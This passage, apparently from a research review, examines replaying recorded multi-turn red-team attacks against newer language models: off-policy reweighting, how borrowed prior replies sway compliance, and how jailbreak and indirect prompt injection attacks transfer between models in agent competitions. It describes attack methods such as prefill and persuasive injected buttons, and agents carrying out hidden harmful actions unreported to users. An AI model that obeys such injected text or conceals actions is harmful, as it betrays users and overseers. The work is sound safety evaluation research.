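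If both the weights and the predictor are wrong, some error remains. Using this predictor with every weight set to 1 gives 31%. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyses how errors in the weights and the predictor affect bias and variance. Prediction would also be difficult in red-teaming, because the predictor would have to estimate how an attack would continue after a first reply that no attacker has answered.

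Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of choices. In their tests it usually beat importance weighting, including on a standard control problem with 100 steps. But the situation in that problem is just two numbers, a position and a speed, while in a conversation it is everything said so far.

Jiang and Li also prove that, for processes like conversations, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least a sum with one term for each step. Each term multiplies the squared weight accumulated so far by the uncertainty that the next event, such as an attacker message, adds to the final outcome. Doubly robust estimation with a perfect predictor reaches this minimum. It can remove the noise from the model's choice of reply, but the noise from the attacker's next move remains, and the accumulated weights magnify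 it. Red teamers' work depends on being hard to predict, so this noise is probably large.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids multiplying ratios across steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues use "curse of horizon" to mean that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their method weights each situation by how often the target policy is in it relative to the source policy, then applies a single ratio for the current action.

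In one example, positions are arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves counterclockwise with the same probability. Over a long run, the weights for whole paths become useless. But each policy visits all positions equally often, so it is enough to weight each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that move.

The method assumes that situations recur and that the source policy visits all of them. A conversation doesn't meet the first assumption, because its full history never recurs. The ratio of how often two models reach a given history is the product of the ratios for the replies in it, so the weights are as large as before. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a predictor to state-based weights so that either can make up for errors in the other, but histories still don't recur. State-based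 weights help only if the evaluator replaces the history with a summary that many conversations share.

### Tests on dialogue systems and agents

Jiang and colleagues' method, ENIGMA, learns such a summary. It trains a network on top of RoBERTa, an existing language model, to estimate how often a target chatbot reaches each point in a conversation relative to the chatbots in the data. ENIGMA doesn't need the older chatbots' probabilities, and it uses the estimated ratios as self-normalised weights on the human ratings.

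The first test used 24 chatbots that sell airline tickets. Twenty people each held five conversations with every chatbot, so each chatbot had 100 rated conversations. ENIGMA estimated each chatbot's score from conversations with the other 23, and the average correlation with the human scores was 0.96. A rival method, which trained a simulated customer to talk to the chatbots, reached 0.73. Among the better chatbots, the correlation was 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the rival method.

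A second test on 29 small-talk chatbots gave a correlation of 0.97. It fell to 0.73 with a tenth of the data, and to 0.65 when the researchers removed the conversations with chatbots similar to the one being evaluated.

That last figure is the most relevant to replay on a new model. Jiang and colleagues chose similar chatbots because no off-policy method works well when the ratios are too large. The 24 ticket sellers differed only in their settings and in how much of one dataset they were trained on. A new flagship model can differ from its predecessor in much more than that, especially in how it refuses. A high correlation also shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true scores. The estimates could all still be too low. The people in these tests wanted to buy a ticket or chat, while an attacker looks for whatever a particular model handles badly.

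Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on language-model agents that answer questions, shop online or solve text games. They gave the importance-weighting methods the source model's token probabilities, which an outside evaluator often can't get. The weights still spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate was about 6 × 10²⁰ on a question-answering task where a closely related model's true average score was 0.165.

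The researchers scored how well each method ranked versions of an agent by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Plain importance weighting averaged −0.61, doubly robust estimation −0.15, and self-normalised weighting 0.48. The researchers attribute the good results of self-normalised weighting partly to ties, which arose when tiny weights rounded to zero.

Their own method avoids weights. It learns from old logs how the environment responds, then runs the new agent in that simulation. The method averaged 0.82, though most of the rankings involved only five versions, and the versions were mainly one agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in. The estimated scores themselves were far off. On one household game, the agent's true success rate at the most random setting was zero, but the estimate was 0.54. A simulated attacker with errors of that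 size might help decide which of several models to test first, but it couldn't supply an attack success rate.

### Grouping replies into classes

An evaluator can build a much simpler summary by hand by sorting replies into refusals, partial help and full compliance. A reply's weight is the probability of its class under the target model divided by the probability of that class under the source model. The evaluator can estimate this without token probabilities by sending the same history to each model 20 or 50 times, classifying the replies and counting each class.

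Class weights are never more spread out than exact ones, because each is an average of the exact weights within its class. For example, suppose the source model refuses 20% of the time, partly helps 30% and complies 50%, while the target model refuses 50%, partly helps 30% and complies 20%. The mean squared weight for one reply is then 1.63. With one reply to correct, 1,000 transcripts give an effective sample size of about 610. This falls to about 140 with four replies and about 8 with ten. Grouping makes short conversations usable but still leaves too little data for long ones.

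*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies a version of this idea to a deployed chatbot. It reduces each turn to a choice of tool and a choice of style, and uses classifiers to estimate how likely the old system was to make each choice. The researchers cap the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They weight each turn separately and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". The weights stay manageable partly because they are not multiplied across turns, which is the step most needed for evaluating a multi-turn attack.

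Like match-or-discard replay, grouping assumes that the details within a class don't matter. The two-turn example shows how large the resulting error might be. Suppose that half of the source model's engaged replies contain a detail that the attacker can exploit, and that F works 80% of the time after those replies and 20% of the time after the others, so the average is still 50%. If only a tenth of the target model's engaged replies contain such a detail, F works 26% of the time after them, and the live success rate is 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 30% = 29.2%. Class weights still give 34%. If the target model's partial answers revealed more than the source model's, class weights would underestimate the success rate instead.

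The evaluator can test part of this assumption on the old transcripts by splitting a class, for instance by whether a partial answer names specific materials, and checking whether the estimate changes. If it does, the classes are too coarse, and finer classes will produce larger weights. The evaluator also needs to check the classifier on both models because the classifier, like a judge, may make different mistakes on a new model's style of refusal.

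*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces classes with a continuous measure of similarity. It applies when an evaluator has human labels for an older model's replies but only unlabelled replies from the newer one. The method converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the labelled replies so that, as a group, they resemble the newer model's replies, and uses the weighted labels to correct automated judges' scores.

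The researchers tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, with GPT-4 as the newer model. The average error in estimating GPT-4's share of the votes was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for doubly robust estimation and 41.4 for plain importance weighting. With a cruder measure of similarity, based on word counts, doubly robust estimation did slightly better than the new method in one of four comparisons.

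In replay, this could help with the judge's errors on single messages, where the new model's replies are available and human labels are scarce. It doesn't supply the attacker's missing reactions, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. They also assume the judges make similar errors on replies with similar meanings. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that texts that differ only in a negation can score as similar on standard measures of meaning but lead to entirely different results. A refusal that discusses the request at length could easily score as similar to an answer.

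### Missing situations and hidden probabilities

If the source model never refused the opening message, the transcripts don't show how attacks end after a refusal. The target model refuses 80% of the time, so its live success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 × 50% = 10%, if every attack fails after a refusal, to 90%, if every one succeeds. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or new data.

Language models rarely give any reply a probability of exactly zero, so coverage often holds in theory but fails in practice. Suppose the source model refuses once in 1,000 attempts. A set of 500 transcripts then has a 61% chance of containing no refusals. Every weight in a set with no refusals is about 0.2, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 500, the maximum. Yet self-normalised weighting gives an estimate of 50% and plain weighting gives 10%, while the true rate is 34%.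 *Open CDLM* (2026), a study of another type of language model, warns that a high effective sample size does not prove that a sample includes the rare cases with large weights. The average weight is a better warning sign here, since it should be near 1 and is only 0.2, but self-normalising hides this by rescaling the weights.

Some sampling settings remove coverage altogether. At a temperature of zero, a model picks its most likely next token, so in principle each history has one possible reply and every other reply has probability zero. Liu, Xiong and colleagues had logs generated at temperature zero and used the model's ordinary token probabilities instead, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

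Exact weights also require probabilities that evaluators often can't obtain. Companies retire old models and may not reveal probabilities for models behind an API. Even full access may not be enough, since many current models reason privately before they answer. The probability of the visible reply is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. Liu, Xiong and colleagues had a similar problem because their software converted many different model outputs into the same action, so they used the probability of one standard wording instead. In *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on fixed conversation histories, human annotators wrote both sides of each conversation, so there is no source model whose probabilities could go in the denominator.

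Weighting by reply class doesn't require token probabilities, but the evaluator must still be able to query the source model or have enough of its replies to estimate how often each class occurs. A team that expects to reweight its transcripts later should therefore store the full replies, the sampling settings and, where possible, the source model's token probabilities. The public Scale AI files contain no model replies, so they don't allow even the class-based correction.

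## What changes when the old model's replies stay in the conversation?

Reweighting can correct how often each kind of earlier reply appears in a last-reply replay, but the source model still wrote those replies. The target model may continue a pattern of compliance in them that it would never have started, so the replay overstates the risk. Or it may treat the history as foreign or suspicious and become more careful than it would be in a live attack, so the replay understates the risk.

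A language model receives the whole conversation as text and has no memory of writing any of it, so a given history has the same effect on its next reply whoever wrote it. Models that reason privately are a partial exception, because some systems pass a model's own earlier reasoning back to it, and the source model's replies come without any. However, the source model's replies may be friendlier, more detailed or more compliant than anything the target would have written at that point.

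### Two errors that can cancel out

In the two-turn example, last-reply replay overstated the live rate of 34% by 12 points, on the assumption that the follow-up F works 50% of the time after an engaged reply from either model. If F instead works at a rate *f* after the source model's engaged replies, the error has two parts:

replay − live = 12 points + 0.8 × (*f* − 50%)

The 12 points come from the wrong mix of histories, and the other part comes from how the target reacts to the old model's replies. If *f* is 35%, the two parts cancel, and the replay gives exactly 34%. A replay that once matched a live exercise may therefore have been right by accident, and it could be far off on the next model.

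Weighting by reply class removes the 12 points. It also shrinks the other part, because engaged transcripts then carry only a fifth of the weight. The estimate is 36% if *f* is 60% and 30% if *f* is 30%. No choice of class weights can remove the rest, because the transcripts contain no engaged replies from the target.

### Continuing what another model began

Some attackers write part of the model's side of the conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such "prefill" attacks are a widespread vulnerability. A last-reply replay unintentionally does something similar whenever the source model had already started to help.

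*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. A simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused. Nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by turn 11, even though the user's messages generally became safer. Earlier concessions may have encouraged later ones. But harmful requests also accumulate as a conversation gets longer, so the decline alone can't show how much of it comes from the model's earlier replies.

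*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) separates some of these influences. The experiment put harmful material into the history, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as tool records, and varied whether the user then asked the model to continue in the same way. The rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0% and 4.8% on both models tested without that request, but exceeded 50% in several conditions with it. Recorded attacks are likely to contain such requests, because an attacker who has gotten a partial answer naturally asks for more. The old model's replies may therefore matter most in transcripts where it complied early.

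Refusals in the history can make a model more or less likely to comply with a later request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a persuasion technique in which someone follows a refused, excessive request with a smaller one. The smaller requests were for a critical opinion about real institutions, and each model's own refusal of the larger version stayed in the conversation. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the smaller request came alone and 65.8% after a refusal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Of the nine models, four became significantly more compliant and three significantly less.

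Opus 5 and Gemini would look about equally compliant in a single-message replay, but their compliance differs by 64 points when the conversation includes one earlier refusal. That difference is real behaviour in a live attack, but it becomes an error when a replayed transcript contains a refusal that the target model would not have given. Such a transcript would make Opus 5 look too compliant and Gemini too cautious.

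Jordan also found that all nine models complied less with a request after first answering a harmless factual question, with drops of 3.7 to 34.5 points. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) suggests that such effects may occur because harmless answers reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. A transcript with an innocuous opening could therefore make a target less likely to comply with the final message than if it received that message alone.

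The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to serious attacks. Jordan's 60 main requests all follow one template. On requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, no model became significantly more compliant after a refusal, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. Jordan also cites a red-teaming study in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the requests refused immediately may have been harder.

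### Borrowed histories in ordinary tasks

The most direct measurements come from tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models finish conversations that each of the others had begun. For a source model *A* and a target model *B*, they calculated

Δ = average score when *A* writes the earlier replies and *B* the last − average score when *B* writes them all.

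Δ is the result of last-reply replay minus the result of user-script replay, with the same user messages in both. On Multi-IF, where each user message adds instructions about format or content, Δ ranged from about −8 to +13 percentage points. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it ranged from about −4 to +4 points. On each test, Δ differed significantly from zero for roughly a quarter of the 72 pairs, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

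Using two models from one developer did not reliably avoid the problem. Switches among OpenAI's GPT-5 models barely changed CoQA scores, but on Multi-IF the small GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies. Part of such a gain comes from the scoring, because Multi-IF scores also reflect how well the earlier replies followed their instructions. Similarly, a red-team judge who reads the whole transcript could count the source model's harmful content against the target.

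Khraishi and colleagues found that adding one number for the source model to one number for the target explained 70% of the variation in Δ on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. However, the target models' numbers correlated at only about 0.2 between the two tests. A sensitivity measured once on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to a half-finished attack, and subtracting it would not be a reliable correction.

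In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues gave five models tasks with the details spread over several user messages. They then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks, while the other four models' scores rose. On tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the change turned 50.9% of the failures into passes and 14.7% of the passes into failures.

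Shorter histories don't explain the effect. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the same task given in a single message. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements made no difference. That figure is probably an overestimate of how often one bad reply caused the worse result, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the results were somewhat random. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

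The study shows that earlier replies can determine an outcome, but it can't show how much they would distort an attack success rate, because its tasks measure capability and its user messages never change. An attacker's next message might cancel or amplify the effect of a changed reply.

### When a good history raises the score

Benchmarks that use reference histories have a related problem. In *CONFETTI*, which tests function calls, Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better as the human-written conversations got longer. The researchers warn that this may be an artifact, because the correct earlier turns can serve as worked examples. They did not test that explanation, and only 25 of their examples had 11 or more user turns.

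A model's score can depend on whether the earlier replies in the conversation are its own. In *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, scores fell by as much as 44.64% when models had to build on their own earlier replies instead of reference ones. Weaker models benefited most from the reference replies. *MT-Eval* (2024) found a similar gap and attributed it partly to errors carrying over from models' own replies and partly to the reference replies serving as examples. GPT-4 showed little gap, which the paper attributes to its low error rate. But the reference replies were GPT-4 outputs that had been checked, so GPT-4 was also the only model reading replies in its own style.

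In a red-team replay, the "worked example" is a harmful answer, and a higher score means more harm. If a cautious target model is given a conversation containing three compliant replies from the old model, it has three demonstrations of how to answer such requests. If the same process occurs in red-team replays, last-reply replay would overstate risk most in the late turns of long transcripts.

An error that affected every model's score equally would not change the models' ranking. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that replies from a weaker model in the history changed absolute scores but usually not rankings. That helps an evaluator who only wants to know which of several models is safest, but an older comparison with live conversations shows that rankings can also change.

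### Recorded histories compared with live conversations

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared all three procedures on four systems that answer questions about a passage. One procedure, like last-reply replay, kept the recorded human answers in the history. Another, like user-script replay, sent the recorded questions but kept each system's own answers. In the third, the live test, people held 1,446 conversations with the systems and judged the answers.

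| Procedure | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers kept (word overlap) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Systems' own answers kept (word overlap) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversations (accuracy, %) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The automatic tests measure word overlap with a reference answer and the live test measures accuracy, so only the models' rankings can be compared. GraphFlow beat BERT when the history contained recorded answers, but came last with live questioners. HAM and ExCorD were effectively tied in live conversations, although ExCorD was clearly ahead with the recorded histories.

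Letting the systems keep their own answers restored the ranking from the live test, but it invalidated many of the questions. In a check of 100 conversations with ExCorD, 23% of the recorded questions no longer made sense or had a different correct answer. The most common fault was a word such as "it" that referred to something the system had never mentioned. The researchers wrote a program to find and repair those references, which brought the results closer to the live ones for most pairs of systems. Even so, every automatic method agreed with the live test about which of two systems had done better on fewer than 70% of passages.

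Live questioners also changed what they asked. About 21% of their questions to GraphFlow had no answer in the passage, compared with 33% to 35% for the other systems. GraphFlow rarely declined to answer, and the researchers think its answers gave people more to follow up on. These were small systems that copied answers from a text, and the recorded histories came from people, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current chat models. The questions changed even though the questioners, unlike attackers, were not trying to exploit differences between the systems.

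Some current safety tests let each model keep its own replies. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), for example, sends fixed user messages about everyday tasks such as cooking, in which an earlier step makes a later one dangerous. Fixed messages suit these tasks because they mostly report what the user has done, so they depend less on the model's replies than an attacker's follow-ups do. Putting all the user messages into one request, which removes the intermediate replies, changed the share of safe conversations by −10.8 to +6.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

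### Do models notice that a reply is not theirs?

If the new model recognised that the old model's replies were not its own, it might treat the whole conversation as suspicious. Wang and colleagues tested recognition and behaviour separately and found them only loosely related.

Researchers chose harmless preference questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text favouring the other option, either into the reply the model was writing or as a complete earlier reply, and let the model continue. They then asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never said yes when the text was its own.

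Models often changed their behaviour without recognising the inserted text as foreign. When that text was a complete earlier reply, the case closest to last-reply replay, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without identifying the reply as foreign in 28% of trials. It identified the reply as foreign but went along with it in only 4%. Across the eight models, the odds of abandoning the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when it contradicted the model's preference than when it agreed. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to identify it as foreign but had little consistent effect on their subsequent behaviour.

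For replay, this suggests that differences in how the two models behave matter more than differences in their style. A target with a strong tendency to refuse would be the most likely to reverse course after a compliant history, whether or not it recognised that another model wrote the replies. Paraphrasing the old replies in the target's style would therefore not prevent the reversal.

Another experiment used 198 conversations on topics such as coding and writing. The researchers replaced one assistant reply with text from another source and asked 14 models how likely it was that somebody had tampered with it. Each model's score was how often it rated a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51.

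Those ratings came in response to a direct question. When the researchers asked the models only to continue, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. On average, the share of replies that continued without questioning the history was about 3 percentage points higher in the altered conversations than in the originals, so there was no sign of added caution.

This is somewhat reassuring for last-reply replay, but the conversations were mostly harmless. The test also placed one foreign reply among replies from a different source, whereas a replay normally takes every earlier reply from the same model, so none stands out. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may be better at recognition.

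Histories with serious misbehaviour produced stronger reactions. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already acted against its developer's intentions, then asked who had written them. Opus 4.5 said it had not written 88% of them. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had written, so the figure may partly reflect a tendency to disown bad conduct even when it is the model's own. In one example they selected, the assistant in the history boasted of committing fraud. Opus 4.5 said it would not have written those replies and refused to continue. If a live attacker could have led the model to that point gradually, a replay would understate the risk.

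Traces left by software can also reveal that a conversation is a replay. Inspect, a widely used testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, added tags to some GPT-5.2 messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. The tags did not appear in the ordinary view of the conversation, but evaluators can find them by inspecting the raw request sent to the target model.

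### Attacks that carry another model's replies

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack works unusually well on the model whose replies it contains. Their benchmark reuses attacks developed on a few small models, and its multi-turn version keeps those models' replies in the conversation. They generated attacks on each of four models with Speak Easy, an automated multi-turn method, then ran each set on all four. The attacks were not markedly more successful on the model that had supplied the replies.

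This is evidence that replies from another model don't greatly reduce an attack's success in that setting. Because the test transferred the attacker's messages and the replies together, it is also evidence that fitting the messages to one model doesn't greatly increase their success against that model. But two opposite effects could have cancelled, as in the arithmetic above, and the conclusion rests on inspecting a four-by-four grid of success rates for one attack method.

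The result may not hold for a large current model. All four models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, scored at chance in the recognition test by Wang and colleagues. A model that can't tell another model's replies from its own is unlikely to treat them differently. The test also doesn't address the 12-point error in the two-turn example, because it doesn't measure how often a target would have produced such a compliant history by itself.

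For short attacks, an evaluator can directly measure how borrowed replies affect the target. In the two-turn example, the evaluator sends the opening message to the target 500 times, which yields about 100 engaged replies. The evaluator then sends the target F after those replies and after 100 engaged replies from the source model, and compares the harm rates. Someone has to check that F still makes sense after each new reply, since it can break like the questions in *Ditch the Gold Standard*. Williams and colleagues measured the error from old histories for OpenAI's forecasts of everyday use, but attack transcripts need a separate measurement because they contain many more replies that a cautious target would not have written.

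## How often do attacks found on one model work on another?

In published tests, the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another ranges from 0% to 90%. Attacks usually transfer from robust models to weaker ones but often fail in the other direction. An archive recorded on an old, weak model can therefore make a new model look safe even though live attackers can still break it.

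Most of the evidence comes from tests of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. The usual attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page. The attack is often a single piece of text, so rerunning it is close to single-message replay and avoids a problem with multi-turn replay, where the recording doesn't include how the attacker would have responded to the new model.

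### Building and reading a transfer matrix

To compare many models, evaluators collect the attacks that succeeded on each model and run all of them on every model. They arrange the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of one source's attacks that succeeded on one target. High numbers along a row mean that attacks found on that source work on many models, while high numbers down a column mean that the target is vulnerable to attacks from many sources.

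The cells on the diagonal, where source and target are the same model, show how often attacks succeed again on the model they were found on. This repeat rate is usually below 100%, because replies are partly random and a single success is enough for an attack to enter the collection. If an attack works one time in five, a persistent attacker will soon record a success, but a single rerun on the same model will fail 80% of the time. Transfer rates are easiest to interpret alongside the repeat rate in the same row. If a source's attacks repeat 50% of the time and succeed on a target 25% of the time, changing the model has halved their success rate.

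An evaluator who replays a mixed archive on one target gets a weighted average of that target's column:

replay rate = sum over source models of (source's share of the archive × source's transfer rate to the target)

The same target can therefore get very different scores from two archives.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

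The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. They then ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% when tested with ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

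Zou and colleagues point out three patterns in their heatmap of the transfer matrix. Attacks that succeeded on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The least robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source model. Attacks that succeeded on OpenAI's o3 were among the most likely to work on other models, but the organisers added o3 late, when participants could already try attacks on it that had worked elsewhere. This may have inflated its transfer rates.

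Some of the transfer comes from reusing templates. One template, with only the harmful task changed, got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B to do so in 33%.

Gray Swan ran a second competition on indirect prompt injection alone, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

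Each scenario gave every model the same fixed conversation, with one marked gap near the end for the attacker to fill in. The target then had a single turn, in which it could use several tools. Rerunning an attack on another model therefore recreates the original test almost exactly. The only earlier replies in the new model's history are those the organisers put there for every model.

The organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and on two others, but skipped scenarios that needed vision when a model lacked it. Overall, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

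The matrix shows a steep difference between sources:

- The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%.
- Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at rates between 12% and 69%.
- Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other target except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%.
- Attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

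Attacks on the Claude and GPT models had repeat rates of at least 50%, about the same as for some of the weakest models, so they were not just lucky single successes. The Opus row is still uncertain, because a rate of 44% from 44 attacks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the attacks are independent. They may not be independent, since one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

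### How the make-up of the archive changes the score

Dziemian and colleagues warn that attacks found on less robust models dominate the collection of 2,679. Nine attacks for every pairing of 13 models and 41 scenarios would have made about 4,800, but too few attacks succeeded against the robust models to fill their share. Attacks found on Opus 4.5 made up 1.6% of the collection. The 2025 collection was spread much more evenly across models, since it held 4,700 of a possible 4,840 attacks.

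The mix of attacks in an archive can greatly change a model's replay rate, even when the model and the replay procedure stay the same. Sonnet 4.5 would have a replay rate of 1% on an archive made up only of attacks from Qwen3 VL, at least 44% on one made up only of attacks from Opus 4.5, and at least 5.3% on one that was nine-tenths Qwen and one-tenth Opus.

Including attacks that were found on a model also raises that model's attack success rate. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% on 2,679 attacks means that about 67 succeeded. At least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. Its rate on attacks found on other models was therefore at most about 1.7%.

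The same issue affects comparisons between old and new models. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two models added after the competition, so the collection contained no attacks found on it, while it contained up to 369 found on its predecessor. Even if all 369 had worked again, removing them would leave Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 36%. So the newer model did resist these attacks better, but the comparison exaggerates the gap.

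The models' robustness rankings also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the least robust when people attacked the models live, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse than it in the replay.

### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped with the methods for analysing the 2026 competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". The report is a second account of the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

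*It's a TRAP!* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as web agents on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. The 630 test cases combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 persuasive texts, each attached to a button or link. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%.

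Every model faced the same 630 cases, and none of the attacks were adapted to a particular model, so the matrix only measures how much the models' failures overlap. GPT-5 failed in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273, and both failed in about 71. Those 71 cases are 88.8% of GPT-5's failures but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's, because DeepSeek-R1 failed in more cases overall.

Some asymmetry would appear even if the two models' failures were unrelated. Attacks from GPT-5 would then succeed on DeepSeek-R1 at its overall rate of 43%, and attacks from DeepSeek-R1 would succeed on GPT-5 at its overall rate of 13%. Both observed rates are about twice as high as that. They have to be raised by the same factor, because whenever two models *A* and *B* face the same attacks,

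(transfer rate from *A* to *B*) ÷ (overall rate on *B*) = (transfer rate from *B* to *A*) ÷ (overall rate on *A*).

The doubling is the evidence that the models share weaknesses, and it is the same in both directions. The gap between 88.8% and 26.0% mostly reflects how often each model fails.

The full results fit this explanation. The order of the models by average transfer is exactly the reverse of their order by overall success rate:

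| Source model | Attacks that succeeded on it | Average transfer to the other five | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 82.5% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 70.4% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 68.9% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% | 67% |

Llama 4 Maverick has the second-highest average, although it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when it wasn't under attack. It may have resisted some attacks only because it never got far enough to click. A high average for a row in a transfer matrix therefore doesn't prove that the source model is well defended.

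Some attacks also worked better than others on every model. 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved buttons, and when Korgul and colleagues compared buttons with links on one email task, buttons worked far more often on all three models tested. The attacks that beat GPT-5 may transfer well largely because most of them used buttons.

Something similar could affect the 2026 competition. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those may have been the easiest scenarios for any model. If so, the Opus row would show how other models did on only easy scenarios, while the Qwen3 VL row would also include hard ones. Comparing the rows on only the scenarios they share would test this.

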